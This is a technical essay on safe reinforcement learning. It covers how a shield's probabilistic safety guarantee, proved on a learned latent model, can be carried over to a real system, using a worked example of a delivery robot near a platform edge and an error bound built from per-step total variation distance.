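# Transferring a shield's formal guarantee from a learned abstraction to the real system

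## Shields, learned abstractions and the gap between model and system

Shielding keeps a reinforcement-learning agent within a stated safety rule. The agent is a program that learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and comes to prefer the actions that earned more. Nothing in this process stops it from trying a disastrous action. A shield is a separate component between the agent and its environment that removes actions that are too risky according to a model of the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea into reinforcement learning. One can prove that the rule holds whatever the agent has learned, because the proof concerns only the shield and the model. The proof also covers the real machine if engineers wrote the model from known physics and erred on the side of caution. When a program has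 fitted the model to data, the proof covers the fitted model, and a further argument has to connect that model to the machine.

### States, policies and safety properties

The usual model is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, an initial state and a transition function P, which gives a probability distribution P(· | s, a) over the next state for each state s and action a. "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the current state and action. A policy maps each state to an action or to a probability distribution over actions. Once a policy is fixed, the process determines the probability of every possible run, which is a sequence of states and actions.

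A labelling function ℓ attaches to each state the simple facts that are true there, such as "fallen" or "red light". A safety property is a condition on the labels along a run, and researchers usually write it in a temporal logic. The common choice is linear temporal logic, which adds to "and", "or" and "not" a few operators for time: X (at the next step), G (at every step), F (at some step) and U (until). For example, G ¬fallen means that at no step has the robot fallen. Alshiekh and colleagues give two examples from plant control: a tank never holds less than one litre, and a valve that opens stays open for at least three seconds. A condition is a safety property only if every run that violates it has a finite beginning, called a bad prefix, that no continuation can repair. "The parcel eventually arrives" is not a safety property, because a parcel that has not arrived after any finite number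 of steps may still arrive later.

In practice, one often asks for safety over a limited number of steps, the horizon H. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write this in a probabilistic logic as "with probability at least 1 − Δ, the condition holds now and at each of the next n steps". Their formula therefore caps the violation probability, which is the chance that a run breaks the property, at Δ.

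### What a shield checks

Alshiekh and colleagues use a car heading for a cliff to show why a shield needs to look ahead. The car has to brake long before the edge, while nothing is wrong yet, so a shield that only checked whether the next state is bad would act too late. The shield has to compute from which states the car can still avoid the cliff.

Their shield allows no violations. Later probabilistic shields allow a little risk, and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical definition. For each state and action, the shield computes the highest probability of staying safe for h steps if the agent takes that action now and then acts as safely as it can. The shield allows the action if that probability is at least 1 − θ. If no action meets this threshold, it allows those whose probability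 is within a small margin κ of the safest action's.

The shield assumes that the agent "then behaves as safely as it can", but nothing obliges the agent to do so. Suppose a step along the edge carries an immediate fall risk of 0.02, after which the robot could stand still at no risk. With θ = 0.02 the shield admits the step every time. A robot that takes it 50 times in a row falls with probability 1 − 0.98^50, about 0.64. Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge that their shield ignores the risk already run, which they accept to keep the computation tractable. Safety also depends on the length of the lookahead. In one of their test environments the agent chooses between two roads of 100 steps, one safe and one more rewarding but risky. With θ = 0.05, the final policy had a 40.1% chance of an unsafe episode when the lookahead was 75 steps or fewer, and a 0.0% chance when it was 100 steps.

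Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the accumulation by having the shield store a violation budget, which is the probability of violation the agent is still allowed. Each choice the shield admits assigns a new budget to every possible next state, and the expected new budget may not exceed the current one. In the model, any policy that takes only actions the shield allows (a compliant policy) therefore keeps the violation probability of the whole run at or below the initial budget. From here on, a modelled risk "under the shield" means a cap on the violation probability of the whole run that holds for every compliant policy.

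### Why the model comes from data

The original construction needs an abstraction of the environment, a simplified model that may be coarse but must be conservative, meaning that it allows for everything the real process can do. For many systems nobody can supply one. Goodall and Belardinelli call the requirement restrictive because the abstraction is often unknown or too complex to write down. Brorholt and colleagues assume that they know which transitions are possible and estimate only their probabilities. For systems with continuous states and unknown equations of motion, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) fits the dynamics during operation with Gaussian processes, a regression method that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction.

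The problem is harder when the agent sees only camera images, because it cannot observe the state directly. Goodall and Belardinelli worked on Atari games, where the agent receives raw pixels and one image can correspond to many states of the underlying machine. They used a world model, a set of neural networks that compress images into a short code and predict how the code will change. Their shield looks ahead by simulating runs in that code. They acknowledge that this loses the strict guarantees of classical shielding, and offer probabilistic bounds instead. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, by He, Gonzalez Leon and Belardinelli, describes an earlier design of this kind, called latent shielding. The shield keeps the agent's action if the predicted probability of a violation is below a threshold and otherwise switches to a safe alternative. They found that an inaccurate model can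 also make the shield block exploration the agent needs to learn.

The encoder φ compresses a real state s into a latent state φ(s), which stands for a group of real states. A learned abstraction, or latent model, is a small Markov decision process over these latent states, fitted to data. At run time, the system encodes its current state, the shield looks up which actions are acceptable in that latent state, and the agent picks one. The real machine carries out the action, and the cycle repeats from the state the machine actually reaches.

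A proof is easier when the latent states are few and discrete. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), one robot's latent state is a vector of 544 numbers, and an exact safety computation over that space is intractable. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) train an encoder with a discrete output so that a probabilistic model checker (a program that computes the probability that a given process satisfies a temporal-logic property) can analyze the resulting abstraction.

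### A robot near an edge

A hypothetical delivery robot moves parcels along a platform with an unguarded edge. Its real state includes its exact position, heading and speed, the weight of the load, the wear of its tyres and the condition of the floor. An encoder reduces the sensor readings to about 200 latent states, one of which might be "about half a metre from the edge, facing it, moving slowly". This is a realistic size for exact computation, since the test environments of Brorholt and colleagues have between 202 and 2,000 states.

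The property is that the robot does not fall within H = 50 steps. Under the shield, the probability of violating it is at most 0.02 in the latent model. The platform's operator requires this probability to be at most 0.05 on the real robot.

### How the model can be wrong

Transition probabilities estimated from logs can be wrong. If the logs contain 300 forward steps from the latent state near the edge, and the robot slipped in 3 of them, the natural estimate of the slip probability is 0.01. But if the true probability were 0.02, 300 steps would still produce 3 or fewer slips about 15% of the time. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested how such errors affect a shield by learning the transition probabilities of three small environments from between 10 and 20,000 samples per state and action. They built one shield on the plain estimates and others on ranges around them. At small to moderate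 sample sizes, the shield built on plain estimates frequently missed the required safety probability, often while earning good rewards, whereas the shields built on ranges met it. They measured safety on only 15 episodes at a time, averaged over three random seeds, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain, though its direction is as expected.

Sampling error is worst where data are scarce, which for a safety model tends to be near failures, because people avoid causing them during data collection. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a robot whose training data contained no examples of entering one failure region. Its safety filter gave optimistic estimates there and could not prevent the failure. In the extreme case, a transition never occurs in the data. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that this absence does not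 prove the transition impossible, however large the dataset, unless one assumes some minimum probability for every transition that exists.

A different error arises when the encoder φ maps unlike states to the same latent state. Suppose the robot slips with probability 0.002 on a dry floor and 0.03 on a wet one, and φ does not distinguish between them. If 90% of the logged steps were on dry floor, the model's slip probability converges to the weighted average, 0.0048. On a wet floor, the true probability is more than six times that. More logging in the same conditions will not help, because 0.0048 is the correct average and the error comes from using one latent state where two are needed. Merging the states also breaks the Markov property, since a robot that has just slipped is probably on wet floor and therefore more likely to slip again, but the latent state does not include this information.

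Hamel-De le Court and colleagues state exactly when merging states does no harm. States that share a latent state must have the same labels and the same available actions, and each action must give them the same probability (or, where the model has ranges, the same set of probabilities) of moving to each latent state. Their proof depends on this condition, which an encoder trained on images has no particular reason to satisfy. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) cites results that an encoder trained to predict its own next output can predict it perfectly while discarding every unstable mode of the system. These modes are roughly the directions in which a small disturbance grows, which are the ones that matter for a robot at an edge.

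Sometimes the sensor data never contained the missing fact. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) separates two cases. In an estimation gap, the observations do not reveal whether a violation is happening now. For example, an ordinary colour camera does not show that a pan is too hot. In a prediction gap, the observations reveal the violation once it happens but did not reveal its cause beforehand. For example, a bottle spills, but no earlier image showed whether it was full. The wet floor is a prediction gap if water does not show on camera.

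A person or program also has to decide which states count as failures. Goodall and Belardinelli assume an expert labelling. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, a classifier trained on examples marks latent states as failures, so any mistake it makes becomes part of the definition of safety. Misread sensors can have a similar effect at run time by making the shield look up the wrong state. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, treat only this problem, taking the dynamics as known and estimating the rates of misreading from labelled data. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) replaces the single reading with a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, and allows an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set.

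### Why the labels have to survive the encoder

Most bounds that connect a latent model to a real system account for wrong probabilities and merged states, but assume label preservation, meaning that a real state and its latent state always carry the same labels. In the notation of Delgrange and colleagues, if φ(s) = s̄ then ℓ(s) = ℓ̄(s̄), where ℓ̄ labels the latent states. This assumption rules out mapping a real failure to a latent state that counts as safe.

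Transition error alone, however small, cannot bound the gap between the computed and real fall risk if φ can map a fallen robot and a standing one to the same latent state. Suppose a robot lying on the gravel below the platform produces much the same picture as a robot standing on a gravel path, and φ maps both to a latent state labelled "standing". The model can still predict every latent transition with exactly the right probability, including the one from "near the edge" to "standing". Its transition error and computed fall risk would both be zero, while the real fall risk could be anything up to 1.

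If the encoder mislabels only some falls, the model understates the risk by the probability of those falls. For example, if the model correctly gives labelled falls a probability of 0.02 within 50 steps, but another 0.04 of runs end in falls that the encoder labels "standing", the real risk is 0.06. The requirement then fails, although every number in the model is correct. Adding the probability that a run meets a mislabelled state could repair the bound, but estimating that probability requires true labels from a source other than the encoder. The reverse mistake, labelling a safe state as a failure, leaves the robot safe but makes the shield block actions it could have allowed.

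Delgrange and colleagues remark that copying the real state's label into the latent state makes the assumption trivially true, since two states with different labels then never share a latent state. This works when a reliable source, such as a tilt sensor, provides the label at run time, but if the label is wrong, copying it preserves the mistake. There is also some evidence that giving labels their own encoder makes a filter more useful. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* compares three designs that differ in where the safety labels enter. The design with a separate encoder trained only on labels refused the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals.

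### Measuring the distance between two predictions

With the labels settled, we still need to compare two probability distributions over latent states. The first is the distribution of the encoded next state after the real system takes action a in state s. The second is the model's prediction from φ(s) and a. In the robot example, the outcomes reduce to "slip" and "no slip", with a true slip probability of 0.04 and a modelled one of 0.01.

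The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event:

d_TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

The two probabilities of "slip" differ by |0.04 − 0.01| = 0.03, and those of "no slip" differ by |0.96 − 0.99| = 0.03, so the distance is 0.03. For a finite set of outcomes, the distance equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each outcome. It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that share no outcome.

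A coupling is a joint distribution of two random processes that leaves each one's own distribution unchanged. It allows one to run the model and the real system side by side and ask how often they part. Draw one random number between 0 and 1, let the model slip if it is below 0.01, and let the real robot slip if it is below 0.04. The joint probabilities are:

| | Model slips | Model does not slip | Total |
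|---|---|---|---|
| Robot slips | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Robot does not slip | 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Total | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 |

The two disagree with probability 0.03. If each had drawn its own number, they would have disagreed with probability 0.04 × 0.99 + 0.96 × 0.01 = 0.0492, so some couplings produce less disagreement than others. The smallest probability of disagreement that any coupling can achieve equals the total variation distance.

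Total variation treats all differences between outcomes alike. The Wasserstein distance takes account of how far apart they are. Given a distance d between outcomes, it is the least average distance over which one has to move probability mass to turn one distribution into the other:

W_d(P, Q) = min over couplings of the expected value of d(x, y), with x drawn from P and y from Q.

If a slip leaves the robot 20 cm from where it would otherwise be, the best plan moves a probability mass of 0.03 over 20 cm, and the Wasserstein distance is 0.6 cm. If a slip moves the robot 100 cm, the Wasserstein distance is 3 cm, while the total variation distance stays at 0.03. Now suppose the model assigns probability 1 to the robot being 50 cm from the edge, but in the real system it is at 51 cm with probability 1. The total variation distance is then 1, the maximum, but the Wasserstein distance is only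 1 cm. The two distances are equal when every pair of different outcomes counts as distance 1, a common choice for discrete latent states. In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023) base the training of their latent model on the Wasserstein distance.

Both distances describe a single step, but the operator's requirement covers fifty. The operator will accept 0.05 for the platform robot, and the figure in the model is 0.02, so the errors of all fifty steps together must fit within the remaining 0.03. This limits how wrong the model may be at any one step.

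## Stating a guarantee that can transfer

The allowance of 0.03 applies only to the claim that the platform robot falls within 50 steps with probability at most 0.05. Suppose the model understates the chance of a fall by 0.0005 at every step. This adds about 0.025 to the risk over 50 steps, which is within the allowance, but about 0.05 over 100 steps, which exceeds it. If the model is wrong only near the edge, the error adds just 0.0025 for a policy that spends five steps there. To judge whether a model is accurate enough, one must first fix the claim by choosing the time span of the property, the policies, the starting states and the confidence.

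### The time span

"The robot does not fall" can mean that it does not fall within H steps, or that it never falls. A third version is discounted, which often makes the mathematics easier. It multiplies the probability of a first fall at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1, and adds up the results:

D = Σ over t of γ^t · P(first fall at step t).

D is also the probability that the robot falls before the run stops, if the run stops with probability 1 − γ before every step.

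Some tools for comparing a model with a system, such as discounted bisimulation metrics, bound only discounted quantities, but the operator's requirement limits the undiscounted probability of a fall within 50 steps. With γ = 0.98, a fall at step 50 is weighted by 0.98^50, or about 0.36. A robot with a discounted fall probability of D = 0.02 could therefore have a 50-step fall probability as high as 0.02/0.36, or about 0.055, which violates the requirement.

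A guarantee over a 50-step horizon does not cover step 51 or anything after it. If the robot makes 20 independent runs a day, each with a fall probability of 0.05, it falls at least once that day with probability 1 − 0.95^20, about 0.64. An operator who cares about the risk of a fall over a whole day should state the property for that period.

### Policies and starting states

A guarantee for a single policy is the easiest to obtain, since the model's errors matter only where that policy takes the robot. But a learning agent keeps changing its policy, and each new policy would need a new argument. A guarantee for every compliant policy still holds after retraining, which is much of the reason for having a shield. However, it requires the model to be accurate wherever any compliant policy can take the robot, including places that the logs hardly cover.

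What the policies can observe also matters. In the latent model, a policy sees only latent states, while the real agent may read the camera directly. In the wet-floor example, the model's slip probability of 0.0048 was an average over dry and wet floors. Suppose wet floor looks slightly different on camera, and the agent has learned to step forward mostly when it sees that difference. Its slip probability is then close to 0.03. The agent is compliant because it takes only allowed actions, but no policy in the latent model behaves the same way. A guarantee for "every compliant policy" should either cover agents like this one or explicitly exclude them.

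The weakest useful claim concerns one starting state. A claim about every state is much stronger and cannot hold literally, because a robot that is already tipping over the edge will fall whatever it does. A claim about the average over several starting states can hide a bad one. For example, an average risk of 0.02 might consist of 0.002 from nine starting states in ten and 0.182 from the tenth. The average needs no separate mathematical treatment, because it can be turned into a claim about one starting state. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) does this by adding an artificial first state from which every action draws the real starting state at random.

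### Confidence

A bound computed from data cannot be certain, because the logs may be unrepresentative by chance. The claim therefore contains two probabilities, as in "with confidence 0.99, the risk of a fall is at most 0.05". The 0.05 limits the chance of a fall during a run, and the 0.99 leaves a 0.01 chance that the logs were unrepresentative enough to make that limit wrong.

A fall in one run does not make the next run more dangerous, but misleading logs affect every run of every robot that uses the model. If somebody collected fresh data, built the shield and ran the robot once, the two risks together would make the chance of a fall at most 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05, or about 0.06.

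### Risk per action and risk per run

The limit also has to apply to the whole run, because risks accepted one at a time add up, as they did for the robot stepping along the edge. At a risk of 0.01 per step, the total risk over 50 steps is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 0.39. To keep the total within 0.05 over 50 equally risky steps, the limit per step would have to be about 0.001. That limit would prevent a robot from taking a step with a risk of 0.01, even if it needed only one such step.

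*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) gives a small example in which each action passes a reasonable test but the total probability of failure still exceeds the limit. The agent passes through three states. In each of the first two, it can take an action that fails with probability 0.1 or one that carries no immediate risk. In the third, a risk of 0.1 is unavoidable, so the safest policy fails with probability 0.1. Suppose the limit on the probability of failure is 0.2. Taking the risky action in the first state and acting safely afterwards gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so a shield that assumes safe behaviour later allows the risky action. The same calculation applies in the second state, so the shield allows the risky action there too. An agent that takes both risky actions fails with probability 0.271, which is above the limit.

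Each risky action adds 0.09 to the risk of the safest choice, and the agent reaches the second risky action with probability 0.9, so the total risk is 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.271. A shield that looks only at the current state cannot track how this excess risk accumulates.

Heck and colleagues define a safe shield by its effect on whole policies. The agent proposes a policy, which may be random and may depend on the full history, and the shield replaces some of its choices. The shield is safe if, for every policy the agent could propose, the resulting policy reaches a bad state from the initial state with probability at most ν. The budget-keeping shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues offers the same kind of guarantee. Heck and colleagues' definition has no time limit, but one can apply it to the robot by adding a step counter to the latent state, which increases the number of states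 from 200 to about 10,000.

Ideally, the shield would also leave every safe policy unchanged. Heck and colleagues prove that for any ν strictly between 0 and 1, there are models where no safe shield can do this. In their example, ν is 0.5 and the agent moves to one of two states with equal probability. Each state offers a harmless action and a fatal one. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one state is acceptable, but a policy that takes it in both fails with certainty. When the agent proposes the fatal action in the first state, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the second, so it must either block some acceptable policies or allow the unacceptable one.

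So building a safe shield requires choosing which risks to allow, and this takes computation. Heck and colleagues start from a shield that allows only the safest actions and go through a log of choices that agents have made. They add each choice provisionally, recompute the highest failure probability that any allowed policy could now reach, and keep the choice only if that probability is at most ν. The time for each recomputation grows in proportion to the number of recorded choices, the length of the longest history, the number of actions and the number of states. In most of their tests, on models of 15 to 87,000 states, the shield came close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 additions. The constructed shields took up to about 430 MB of memory, compared with at most about 10 MB for the classical shield. A version that learns between episodes answered 700 to 1,800 queries per second,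 which is more than enough for a delivery robot.

In return, the limit on the whole run holds. In a power-management task with ν = 0.05, a shield that judged actions one at a time allowed every action, and the agent failed with probability 0.479. The constructed shield reduced this to 0.050 while still allowing 85% of the agent's choices. The classical shield allowed 77% and prevented all failures. Updating the shield after every step, instead of between runs, breaks the guarantee, even though each successive shield is safe when used alone.

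Heck and colleagues assume the Markov decision process is fully known, so their ν corresponds to the robot's 0.02, a limit that holds in the model.

### Why "never" resists transfer

Suppose that in the model a parked robot is safe for ever, while the real one has a chance of 10^-6 per step of rolling off. The error is tiny. What it does to the violation probability depends entirely on the time span:

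| Claim | Violation probability in the model | On the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| No fall within 50 steps | 0 | 0.00005 |
| No fall within 1,000 steps | 0 | 0.001 |
| No fall within 1,000,000 steps | 0 | 0.63 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| No fall ever | 0 | 1 |

Better modelling does not help with the last row. With a real chance of 10^-9, the robot would last a thousand times longer on average, but the unbounded violation probability would still be 1. That probability is 0 only when the chance is exactly 0, so it is a discontinuous function of the transition probabilities.

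The discontinuity can also lead an agent to choose a bad policy. Alur and colleagues call two models δ-close if they have the same states, actions and labels and no transition probability differs by more than δ. They show that, for some safety properties, the best policy in a δ-close model can satisfy the property with probability 0 in the true model, however small δ is. Suppose the robot can either stay parked, which is perfectly safe, or jump off the platform, which is certain to break it. In the model, however, staying parked carries a risk δ of failure at every step, and jumping has probability δ of landing the robot somewhere it stays safe forever. Staying parked then eventually fails with probability 1, so the best policy in the model is to jump. Discounted rewards avoid this problem because a small enough error in the model reduces the reward only slightly.

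### The same obstacle in learning theory

A learning algorithm is probably approximately correct, or PAC, if it comes within a chosen error ε of the best policy with a chosen probability 1 − δ. Here δ is the probability of failure, no longer a distance between models. The number of samples the algorithm needs may depend on ε, δ and the size of the system, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that a formula of linear temporal logic (LTL) allows such an algorithm in every environment exactly when the formula is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps always settles whether a run satisfies it. For example, "no fall in the first 50 steps" is finitary, but G ¬fallen is not. Alur and colleagues independently proved the negative result for safety properties.

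The proof by Yang and colleagues uses two environments that are hard to tell apart. In both, the agent waits in a state with two actions, and each action leaves it there with probability 1 − p. Otherwise the agent moves on for good. In one environment the first action leads to a good state and the second to a bad one, and in the other environment the two are swapped. Until the agent has seen an exit, its data are the same in both, and it can only guess which action to avoid. The chance of seeing no exit in N samples is at least (1 − p)^N, from which it follows that any PAC algorithm needs

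N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05, this is 2.3 million samples when p = 10^-6 and 2.3 billion when p = 10^-9. Because p is unknown, no number chosen in advance is enough. Yang and colleagues also ran existing algorithms on such environments with p between 0.1 and 0.001, and the number of samples needed for a 90% success rate rose steeply as p fell.

These theorems are about finding a nearly optimal policy, but their argument also applies to transfer, which requires bounding the risk of policies that a shield already allows. A log with no falls is consistent with a robot that cannot fall and with one that falls once in a billion steps. Their unbounded risks are 0 and 1, so any upper bound valid for both must be 1. A method can still report the best bound its data support. Yang and colleagues describe such a method, but its error bound is also 1 in the worst case.

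A finite horizon mostly removes the difficulty, because transitions too rare to appear in the logs also add little risk. An unnoticed hazard would need a probability of about 0.0002 per step to add 0.01 to the 50-step risk. A hazard with that probability would appear at least once in 11,500 logged samples of the relevant state and action with probability 0.9.

### Knowledge that restores transfer

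Some requirements are unbounded, and for these the data must be supplemented with outside knowledge. Knowing which transitions are possible is enough. If engineers know that a parked robot can roll, they give rolling a positive probability in the model, and the unbounded risk is 1 both in the model and in reality. If they know it cannot roll, the risk is 0 in both.

Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, turned this into a bound by extending an earlier result of Solan's on Markov chains. Two models are structurally equivalent if, for every state and action, the same next states have positive probability. Let d be the largest difference between corresponding transition probabilities, η the smallest positive probability in one of the models, and |S| the number of states. For a broad class of unbounded properties that includes all of linear temporal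 logic, the optimal probabilities in the two models then differ by at most

(1 + d/η)^(2|S|) − 1.

The bound also covers the worst policy that complies with the shield, if one models the agent as an adversary that tries to fall using only the actions the shield allows.

The exponent arises because each long-run probability is a quotient of two polynomials in the transition probabilities, with no negative coefficients and with degree at most |S|. If every transition probability in the model is correct to within a factor of 1 + ε, each polynomial is correct to within a factor of (1 + ε)^|S| and the quotient to within (1 + ε)^(2|S|). The bound therefore depends on relative error. For example, a robot that at each step falls with probability 10^-6, docks safely with probability 2 × 10^-6, and otherwise waits will eventually fall with probability 1/3. A model that has both numbers right to within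 10% gives an answer between 0.29 and 0.38. A model that leaves out the fall gives 0, and the bound does not cover it because 0 is not within any factor of 10^-6.

The bound is weak in practice. With 200 latent states and η = 0.001, keeping the difference within 0.03 requires d to be below about 7 × 10^-8. Estimating a probability of 0.001 that precisely would take more than a hundred billion samples. Chatterjee gives an example showing that no general bound can be much better for small errors. A particular robot may well be less sensitive than the worst case, but this would have to be proved.

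Chatterjee argues that the assumption is often realistic, since designers usually know which variables a step can change and lack only the probabilities. This is convincing for a hand-written model but less so for a learned encoder, because nobody designed the latent states or has a list of the possible transitions between them.

The alternative is a known lower bound on every non-zero probability. Yang and colleagues cite an algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues that achieves a PAC guarantee this way. If no possible transition has a probability below 0.001, then a given possible transition has at most a 1% chance of not appearing in 4,603 samples of its state and action, so one can treat a transition still unseen after that many samples as impossible with 99% confidence. But one cannot confirm the lower bound from the data, and merging states can produce probabilities below it. Suppose every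 non-zero slip probability in the real system is at least 0.002, and the robot slips with probability 0.03 on wet floor and never on dry. If a latent state merges wet and dry floor, and one logged step in a thousand is on wet floor, the merged state has a slip probability of 0.00003. Where runs end by themselves, a limit on their expected length can replace the lower bound.

### Writing the claim down

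The robot's requirement is finite, so it needs none of this extra knowledge. The operator has fixed the limit and the horizon. Suppose the operator also accepts 99% confidence and every run begins at the loading point. The full claim is then:

| Part of the claim | Entry for the robot |
|---|---|
| Property | No fall within H = 50 steps, with a tilt sensor deciding what counts as a fall |
| Policies | Every policy that takes only actions the shield allows, including policies that read the camera directly |
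| Start | At rest at the loading point, s₀ |
| Limit | Violation probability at most 0.05 |
| Confidence | At least 0.99, over the collection of the logs |
| Assumptions | The encoder preserves the label "fallen"; the floor, loads and tyres stay within the range that the logs cover |

In one sentence: with confidence at least 0.99, every compliant policy that starts at s₀ makes the real robot fall within 50 steps with probability at most 0.05. In symbols, the inequality that has to hold with this confidence is

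P_real(fall within 50 steps | policy π, start s₀) ≤ 0.02 + 0.03 for every compliant policy π.

The 0.02 comes from the shield's proof on the model. The 0.03 is the most that the model's errors may add over the whole run, and only errors that understate the risk count toward this limit.

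## Adding up one-step errors over a finite run

The 0.03 is an allowance for a whole run, but a model's error is easiest to define at a single step. To extend the single-step error to a run, we can imagine the real robot and the model starting together at the loading point and ask how likely they are to have diverged by step 50.

For a real state s and an action a, let the one-step error e(s, a) be the total variation distance between the distribution of φ(s′), where s′ is the real robot's next state, and the model's predicted distribution over latent states, P̄(· | φ(s), a). The worst-case one-step error α is the largest e(s, a) over all real states and actions. The maximum can be limited to the states that some compliant policy can reach within H steps and the actions the shield allows there, because the argument below involves only those.

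### Running the robot and the model together

The first case is an agent that chooses each action using only the latent history, meaning the latent states and actions so far. The robot's run and the model's run both begin in φ(s₀). As long as their latent histories agree, the agent takes the same action in both (if it chooses at random, both runs use the same random number). The distributions of the robot's and the model's next latent states are then at most α apart, whatever real state the robot is in. The two next states can therefore be coupled so that they differ with probability at most α.

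Runs that are still together therefore stay together for one more step with probability at least 1 − α, and for all H steps with probability at least (1 − α)^H. If they do, they have passed through the same latent states. Since the encoder preserves labels, either both have fallen or neither has. Only runs that part can make the two violation probabilities differ, so

|p_real − p_model| ≤ 1 − (1 − α)^H ≤ Hα.

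The simpler bound Hα holds because the chance that at least one of H events happens is at most the sum of their chances. The argument doesn't depend on what happens after the runs diverge. The same bound applies to any property determined by the labels of the first H steps, not just falling.

For the platform robot, with 0.02 in the model and H = 50, the numbers are:

| α | 50α | 1 − (1 − α)^50 | Real risk at most (using the smaller gap) |
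|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.025 |
| 0.0006 | 0.03 | 0.0296 | 0.050 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.0488 | 0.069 |
| 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.222 | 0.242 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.636 | 0.656 |

With α = 0.001, the simple bound raises 0.02 to 0.07, which exceeds the required limit of 0.05. Meeting that limit requires an α of at most 0.0006. At α = 0.02, the simple bound is 1.02, which gives no information because a probability can't exceed 1, and the sharper bound is not useful to the operator either.

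An α of 0.0006 is a strict requirement. If a slip has probability 0.01 in a latent state of the model, its true probability must not exceed 0.0106 in any real state that the encoder maps to that latent state. The permitted error is inversely proportional to the horizon, so a run of 500 steps would need an α of 0.00006.

### An agent that sees more than the shield

The operator's claim also covers agents that read the camera directly, but the argument is incomplete for them. As the wet-floor example showed, the latent model may have no policy that behaves like such an agent, so we can't just run the agent in that model.

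One can, however, build a stand-in. For every latent history h, let the policy σ take each action with the probability that the real agent takes it after h:

σ(a | h) = P_real(a | h).

If the shield uses only the latent history h to decide which actions to allow, then σ is a compliant policy in the model, because the real agent takes only allowed actions and so σ does too. Its risk in the model is therefore at most 0.02, provided that the shield's proof covers randomised policies with memory, as the whole-run guarantees described earlier do. The shield may keep its own memory, such as a violation budget, as long as it computes that memory only from latent states and the actions it has allowed.

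It remains to compare the next latent states. After history h and action a, the robot could be in any of several real states, and its next latent state follows a mixture:

q(· | h, a) = Σ over s of P_real(s | h, a) · P(φ(s′) = · | s, a).

Each distribution in this mixture lies within α of the model's prediction, so the mixture does too. For any event, if several probabilities are each within α of the model's probability, their weighted average is as well. The coupling then works as before and gives the same bound, with q for the real system, P̄ for the model and σ choosing the actions in both.

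The agent's observations affect only the weights in the mixture. The agent that steps forward mostly on wet floor puts more weight there, so its slip probability moves from the model's 0.0048 towards 0.03. The bound allows for this because α is a maximum over real states, which makes it at least 0.0252 here. But with an α that large, the gap could reach 0.72 over 50 such steps. Comparing the model's 0.0048 with the average slip rate in the logs would have shown almost no error, and a guarantee based on that comparison would have been false for this agent.

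The argument fails if the shield itself reads more than the latent history. Suppose that one fast step past a pillar carries a fall risk of 0.02 in the model, and the shield allows one such step per run. An engineer adds a moisture sensor, whose reading is not in the latent history, and lets the shield allow a second fast step whenever the floor reads dry. Now σ sometimes takes two fast steps, which the shield in the proof would forbid, so the cap of 0.02 does not apply to σ. By the coupling, the real risk is still close to σ's risk in the model, but on a dry day that risk is 1 − 0.98², or about 0.04. A dry floor does not make the second step safe enough to ignore, because if α is 0.0001, the true risk of a fast step is at least 0.0199 on any floor.

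Using a sensor only to remove actions does not weaken the guarantee, because the shield has already allowed the actions that remain. If a sensor reading is to permit actions the shield would otherwise block, one has to add the reading to the latent state and redo the proof.

### The simulation lemma

Reinforcement-learning researchers call this kind of result the simulation lemma, after Kearns and Singh's *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). The lemma compares the expected total reward that a policy earns in two models with similar transition probabilities. If the first fall earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, the expected total is the probability of a fall.

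Goodall and Belardinelli adapt the lemma to safety over n steps to justify approximate model-based shielding, their method for Atari games. They first show, correctly, that if the one-step distance is at most α everywhere, the two distributions over states at step t differ by at most αt. They then conclude that the probabilities of staying safe for n steps differ by at most αn/2, which is too small by a factor of about two. Their proof bounds the chance of an event during the whole run by the distance between state distributions averaged over the n steps. That average can be too small, because a robot that falls halfway through a run is on the ground for only half of the steps, yet the whole run counts as unsafe.

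An operator who relied on αn/2 would accept α = 0.0012 for the platform robot. Suppose the model's fall probability is 0.000404 at every step, or 0.02 over 50 steps, and the true per-step probability is 0.0012 higher. The real robot then falls with probability 0.077 over the same 50 steps. The paper's theorem requires α to be at most ε/n to estimate the safety probability within ε by simulation. Since sampling error accounts for half of ε, the limit should be ε/(2n).

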